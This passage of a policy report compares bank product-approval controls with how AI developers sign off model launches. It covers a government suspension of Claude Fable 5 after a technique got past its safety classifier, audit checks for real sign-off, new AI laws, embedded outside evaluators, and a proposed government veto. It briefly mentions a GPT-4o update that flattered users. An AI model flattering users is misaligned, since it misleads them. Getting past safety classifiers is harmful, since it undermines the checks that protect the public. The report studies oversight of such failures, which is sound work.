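By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that, by its own figures, blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases, but also blocked more harmless coding requests. The Commerce Department's AI testing centre tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, judged both extraordinarily strong. If so, better safeguards can't fully explain why the government changed its mind.

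Anthropic's promises also seem to have counted. According to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026), Lutnick cited the company's promises to look for and address security risks, cooperate with the government on protocols for current and future models, and report malicious activity. The department could reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke these promises or circumstances changed. This resembles a conditional approval, except that the government set the conditions. *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (NDTV Profit, 2026) quotes Lutnick as writing that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" the model, although pre-release testing under the president's June order is voluntary.

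Much of the dispute arose because nobody had agreed beforehand how serious a bypass must be to justify withdrawing a model. Anthropic has since proposed scoring each bypass on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort an attack takes, and how easily others could find the technique. Anthropic says Amazon's technique would score low on added ability. The company drew up the scale after the dispute and had reason to favour criteria that support its side, but with an agreed scale both sides could at least argue about evidence.

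A developer can also prepare a partial restriction to use instead of shutting a model down. Fable 5 now passes blocked requests to an older model, Opus 4.8. Anthropic could have sent all security questions to Opus 4.8 for a few days while it investigated. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that a fix or a pause would have avoided the order.

### How quickly a firm can withdraw each product

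Willison (2026) ran a script that repeatedly sent Fable 5 a greeting. The answers stopped at 9:59 p.m. on 12 June, less than five hours after the order. OpenAI took about a day to replace the GPT-4o update, but it was restoring an older version for everyone and had already reduced the flattery by changing the model's instructions. The tested fallback version that helps with launch deadlines is therefore also useful after launch, unless attackers have since learned new ways around its safeguards.

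A bank can also stop selling a note within a day, but regulators take much longer to restrict a whole type of security. Turbo certificates, for example, are leveraged bets that become worthless if a price reaches a set level. BaFin, the German financial regulator, found that about 74% of retail clients who traded them between 2019 and 2023 lost money, more than €3.4 billion in total. Mondaq's *Latest information on the BaFin's general administrative order regarding turbo certificates* reports that BaFin gave firms eight months to apply its new rules, rather than the three it first proposed.

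A review after launch can also show that a ban is unnecessary. BaFin had announced a ban on selling retail clients credit-linked notes, whose repayment depends on whether certain borrowers default. After the industry adopted a voluntary code, BaFin monitored 106 new notes and dropped the ban, according to CMS Law-Now (2017).

| Product | Time needed to stop new use | What remains afterwards |
|---|---|---|
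| Security sold to clients | A day if the bank decides; months under a new rule | Contracts until they mature or the bank buys them back |
| Model on the developer's servers | Under five hours for Fable 5; about a day for the GPT-4o update | Answers and code that users have already copied |
| Published weights | The developer can remove its own download page at once, but not other people's copies | Every copy, including altered ones |

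A stopping threshold cannot protect anyone from copies of a model's weights that are already in circulation. A developer could first offer the model on its own servers, apply the threshold there, and publish the weights only if the model passes. That would catch faults such as flattery, but it would not replace the tests of further training that OpenAI's framework calls for before weights are released.

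## Checking from outside whether sign-off is real

An approval file usually contains a risk assessment, a date and a signature, whether or not the committee had any real power to refuse. An auditor, director or regulator therefore has to look for signs that the committee could have said no, and some of those signs are outside the file.

### Six checks inside the firm

The auditor should first draw a sample of launches from price lists, trading-system codes or the developer's deployment log, because the approval register leaves out any launch that skipped review. The sample must include changes that the firm classed as minor. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a firm fully reviewed 12 launches in a year and classed 400 changes as minor. She reads all 12 files and a random 60 of the 400, and finds none misclassified. If 18 of the 400 were misclassified, there would be about a 5% chance that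 her sample missed them all. So she can rule out widespread misclassification, but not ten cases. She would probably find more cases by choosing the changes that earned the most money or gave a model new tools, but that sample wouldn't show how common the problem is.

Next she compares four dates for each launch: when the firm first promised a launch date, when the reviewers received the finished product, when they completed their tests and when they signed. A signature two days before launch may be harmless if the tests ended three weeks earlier and the committee meets once a month. It is a bad sign if the finished product arrived that same week. If reviewers signed 17 of 20 launches in the last three days before a date announced months earlier, the reviews probably ended because time ran out. She should also ask how often a reviewer's question moved the date. If that never happened in 20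 launches, she should doubt the review, unless the firm announces dates only after sign-off. But she can't learn from the dates what would have happened if somebody had refused.

The third check is to read the objections and find out what happened to each one. The sponsor may have changed the product, the committee may have set a condition, somebody may have overruled the objection, or nobody may have answered it. She should also compare the first proposal with what the firm launched. If the cap on the illustrative five-year note fell from €200 million to €50 million after risk staff commented, the review had an effect, even though the file records an approval. At OpenAI, she could start with the two models whose release the safety committee formally asked to delay, according to its chair's testimony.

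The file won't include objections that people made by phone or kept to themselves. But a file with no objections isn't proof of pressure, since the control staff at UBS mostly saw nothing to object to. Early drafts can help. If a draft rated a risk "high" and the final version rated it "moderate", with no new test in between, somebody should be able to explain the change.

Then she counts overrides, waivers and overdue conditions, though, as with refusals, a low count proves little on its own. Suppose that two firms each launched 40 products. One granted six waivers, all with end dates, and has no overdue conditions. The other granted no waivers but has 30 overdue conditions, and three times it relaxed a requirement while a launch was waiting for approval. An auditor who counted only waivers would prefer the second firm. She should therefore also count requirements relaxed while a launch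 was waiting for approval, and note how old each overdue condition is.

The fifth check is of the risk officer's pay and job security. The auditor reads the officer's contract and finds out who approved her last few bonuses and who can dismiss her. At an AI developer, the auditor should also check how many company shares the officer owns. If she holds $5 million of stock and a delay would lower the price by 4%, refusing the launch would cost her $200,000. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic requires its outside evaluators to hold no stake in the company. Few employees who review launches could meet that condition. This check shows how much pressure a reviewer is under, but not whether she gave in to it.

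Interviews come last, because by then the auditor knows whom to ask and about what. She should choose the names herself, include people who have left, and speak to them without a manager or company lawyer in the room. She can ask when they learned the launch date, who answered their objections and what happened to them afterwards. People who lost an argument may remember it unfairly, and some disputes, like the one over Paul Moore's dismissal from HBOS, are never settled, so she should interview the sponsors too. If several people separately describe a meeting that settled the launch before the review began, that is strong evidence that the review could not have ended in refusal.

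### What bank examiners can see and stop

Bank examiners can carry out all six checks. They can demand documents and question staff, and at the largest banks some of them work on site all year. They mostly assess the approval process and leave individual products to the bank. If the process is weak, they can order the bank to fix it or to hold more capital. EU supervisors can also restrict a bank's business or make it reduce the risk in particular products. American supervisors can require a bank to get written clearance for new products, as in the appeal over prepaid cards, or stop it from growing, as the Federal Reserve did with Wells Fargo.

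These powers matter even when nobody uses them, because a head of risk who refuses a product can tell the desk that examiners may read the file. Their main weakness is that examiners usually keep their findings confidential, so the public can't tell how thoroughly they checked. Examiners can also be late, as when the Swiss supervisor published its verdict on UBS after the bank had lost the money.

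### What AI developers must show, and to whom

Nobody outside an AI developer has comparable access by law, although several governments now have a right to some information about launches.

| Rule | What outsiders get | Power over a launch |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | A report to the European Commission on why the risk is acceptable | The Commission can restrict or withdraw a model, but the developer needs no prior consent |
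| California's SB 53, since January 2026 | A public summary of the risk assessment by the time of launch | Fines, but no power to block |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Published safety rules and reports of serious incidents | Fines, but no power to block |
| Illinois's audit requirement, from 2028 | An outside audit | None from the audit itself |
| White House accord, September 2026 | An external auditor chosen by the company, and reports to a board committee | Voluntary |

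The EU's code comes closest to asking for an approval file like a bank's. Developers who sign its safety chapter promise to decide before release whether a model's risks are acceptable, and not to release it if they aren't. They must tell the Commission how they made the decision and whether outsiders contributed to it. The code also expects a senior manager who does not run research or products to monitor the risk, much like a bank's chief risk officer. But a developer can decline to sign, as Meta did, and show another way that it complies with the Act. OpenAI writes that its own justification draws on the Safety Advisory Group and on external experts "as available and appropriate", so a decision can be properly documented without input from any outside expert.

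Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, run its own tests on a model, order a developer to reduce a risk, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. As with a veto, the launch goes ahead if the Commission has not yet reacted, and by the time it does, people may already have used the model to cause harm.

California requires large developers to publish a framework that explains, among other things, how they review their risk assessments when deciding to deploy a model. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, including when a developer breaks its own framework, which gives companies a reason to promise less. Not For Private Gain points out that OpenAI risks these penalties if it breaks its newer governance framework, which leaves out several commitments in the older Preparedness Framework.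 These include stopping development at the Critical level and having the advisory group judge whether safeguards suffice. In the newer framework, OpenAI also says only that it "may" seek outside input. OpenAI says the older framework is meant to go beyond the law and that it will keep using both. An auditor should still ask which framework governed a particular launch.

SB 53 also protects staff who report serious dangers. Large developers must provide an anonymous channel and share the reports with their directors at least every quarter. This gives OpenAI's reviewers a legal route to the board that the company's own framework doesn't promise. But a quarterly report would be too slow for a launch planned for next week.

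New York's version puts oversight in the state's Department of Financial Services, which also supervises banks. Before the law was final, lawmakers removed a ban on releasing models that create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, so the department won't be able to stop a launch on that ground. The audits in Illinois could be more useful for judging sign-off, but only if auditors can read the approval files and talk to staff as well as check the published rules.

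The White House accord, signed by Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia, resembles a bank's lines of defence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists four layers: internal controls, an internal team that checks them, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that receives reports and ensures that the company fixes problems. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord establishes no common government-appointed auditor and no single testing method. A company could therefore satisfy the third layer with a narrow audit that doesn't cover launch decisions. The board committee might hold back a model to get problems fixed, but the accord doesn't list a power to do so.

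American officials can also look at models before release, but only if companies volunteer, under a June order that Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) explains. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all welcomed the order, according to Fortune (2026). Members of Congress have less power. When Senator Chris Van Hollen thought that OpenAI might be unable to monitor GPT-6 Astra, he posted a demand on X that the company remove it from public use, which OpenAI was free to ignore (reproduced in The Tribune's *It doesn't go nearly far enough*, 2026).

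### Evaluators who work inside the developers

In September 2026 Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI both pledged to let outside evaluators work inside their companies with the access an employee would have. Anthropic acted first, announcing on 15 October that six people from METR had company computers, office space and roughly the same internal access as its own risk assessors. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that METR can't access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may publicly dispute without revealing the hidden text. Anthropic's other evaluators have fewer rights, and those in the lowest of its three tiers need the company's approval to publish.

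Anthropic compares this arrangement with the resident examiners whom regulators place in large banks, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). The access is comparable, but the company concedes that the comparison is imperfect. Regulators choose a bank's examiners and can punish the bank, whereas Anthropic chose METR, and METR can only publish what it finds. Six people is also a very small team. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs argues in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that such a team would spend most of its capacity keeping up with internal documents. His warning is fair, although he sells security services. The team could still read a sample of approval files if somebody asked it to.

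OpenAI's agreements of 16 November give outsiders less. Apollo Research will have six people inside the company for four months and will publish two reports. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, quotes a rule that matters for the sixth check. Apollo can't publish anything based on discussions with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. Suppose a safety researcher tells Apollo that her manager asked her to drop an objection, and there is no written record. OpenAI could keep her account out of the report by declining to attest to it, and Apollo could tell readers only that something was missing.

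Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that in many cases OpenAI approves the members of the assessors' teams and can choose which staff they speak to. Mother Jones' parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but the terms the article describes come largely from the announcements. An auditor who can't choose her own interviewees will probably not meet the people who objected most. thezvi welcomes the agreements and hopes they are a first step, but thinks they fall short of Altman's pledge.

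Time is another limit. Two METR staff and a third researcher investigated OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack. They had two days on site at first and six in total. They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they described as having "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". A team with six days should examine a few launches in depth.

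### What published reviews have examined

No published review appears to have gone through an AI developer's approvals launch by launch. One of the most detailed public examples of outside review is METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which covers part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. The reviewers saw five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version, as well as a draft of the company's internal review, and Anthropic answered more than two dozen of their questions. METR tried to mark where its conclusions relied on evidence readers can't see. This method is good for testing whether a risk report's conclusions follow from its evidence, but a sound report doesn't show that anyone had the power to act on a bad one.

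METR has since used Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff for a different purpose. It estimated that the company was improving its models' ability on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as in 2025, KTVU reports. An outside team with the same kind of access could ask staff about refused or delayed launches.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, takes a broader approach in its AI Safety Index. For the July 2025 edition, a panel of outside experts graded seven developers on 33 indicators, using public documents and the companies' survey answers. Anthropic got the best overall grade, a C+. The index helps readers compare what companies promise and disclose. But a company can earn credit for a well-written release policy that its managers ignore, and the panel did not have the files that would reveal this.

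Not For Private Gain's review of OpenAI deals more directly with sign-off, although the campaigners also had to rely on public records. They want OpenAI's first annual report on its mission to disclose when and how the safety committee delayed a release, how the committee learned of incidents, and how much money and staff it has. They also want to see the board resolution that defines the committee's powers. The review mentions, but does not assess, claims that OpenAI broke California's AI safety law when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. Dated minutes and test results would probably settle such a dispute faster than an argument over published policies.

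### Whether government should be able to block a release

Amodei has argued for a government veto since June 2026. He compared AI models with aircraft and wrote that authorities should block or reverse the release of those that fail high safety standards. His November essay describes a fuller system. In Mathur's summary, government agencies or testers they license would examine frontier models, and regulators could block internal training and internal use as well as commercial release. Developers would have to assess risks before each stage. These rules would cover cases like the Hugging Face attack, which took place before the model involved reached customers.

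Amodei offers this as an early outline. It would take the final decision away from the chief executive, including Amodei himself, and a reviewer who objected could point to a regulator who might agree. It also addresses the problem of careful companies losing ground when they wait, because their American rivals would face the same test.

One objection is that such rules favour incumbents. The Blaze's *America doesn't need Dario Amodei's permission to build* (2026), written about his September essay, argues that large firms can absorb compliance costs and influence the standards more easily than newcomers. If testing a model costs a hypothetical $20 million, a company with $60 billion in revenue pays 0.03% of its revenue and a start-up with $200 million pays 10%. Lawmakers could exempt small companies, as California does from its heaviest duties, but a small company may still be able to build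 a dangerous model. It would be better for government to pay for the tests or charge fees in proportion to revenue. Large firms' influence over the standards is harder to address, because regulators will need expertise that is mostly found in the companies they regulate.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) questions why the industry should police itself and notes that Anthropic was leading the race when Amodei called for slowing it. The November proposal partly answers this objection by giving the decision to regulators. A power to block would also apply first to the companies with the most capable models, which for now include Anthropic.

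Others think the proposals are too weak. After the September essay, Congressman Ro Khanna demanded a ban on self-improving AI, along with civil liability and criminal penalties. Liability would give a chief executive a reason to count harm to outsiders when deciding whether to launch. Amodei now wants to keep existing liability alongside the new rules. thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports both, but doubts that the required reports and tests would have much force. He thinks any developer could write a risk report that meets the letter of the law, and notes that Anthropic already has one framework for SB 53 and another for its own use.

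A government can also block the wrong model. The Blaze recalls that OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2 in 2019, when Amodei was its research director, over fears that now look exaggerated. The suspension of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 is a more serious warning, because the public case for it was weak. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* itself asks for a power to block or deter dangerous releases without "overly broad or heavy-handed" regulation. A law could limit the risk of wrongly blocking a model by setting the standard in advance and requiring written reasons and a quick appeal.

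The law would also have to state what happens if the regulator hasn't decided by the planned launch date. If the model may go on sale anyway, an understaffed agency will let dangerous models through by default. If it may not, the agency can block any model by doing nothing, which is the power OpenAI denied its own advisory group. For models near a capability threshold, waiting is the better default, since a few weeks' delay does far less harm than such a model could. The law should let the developer take a late decision to court, and require the agency to publish how long each review took, so that outsiders can check the regulator's sign-off too.
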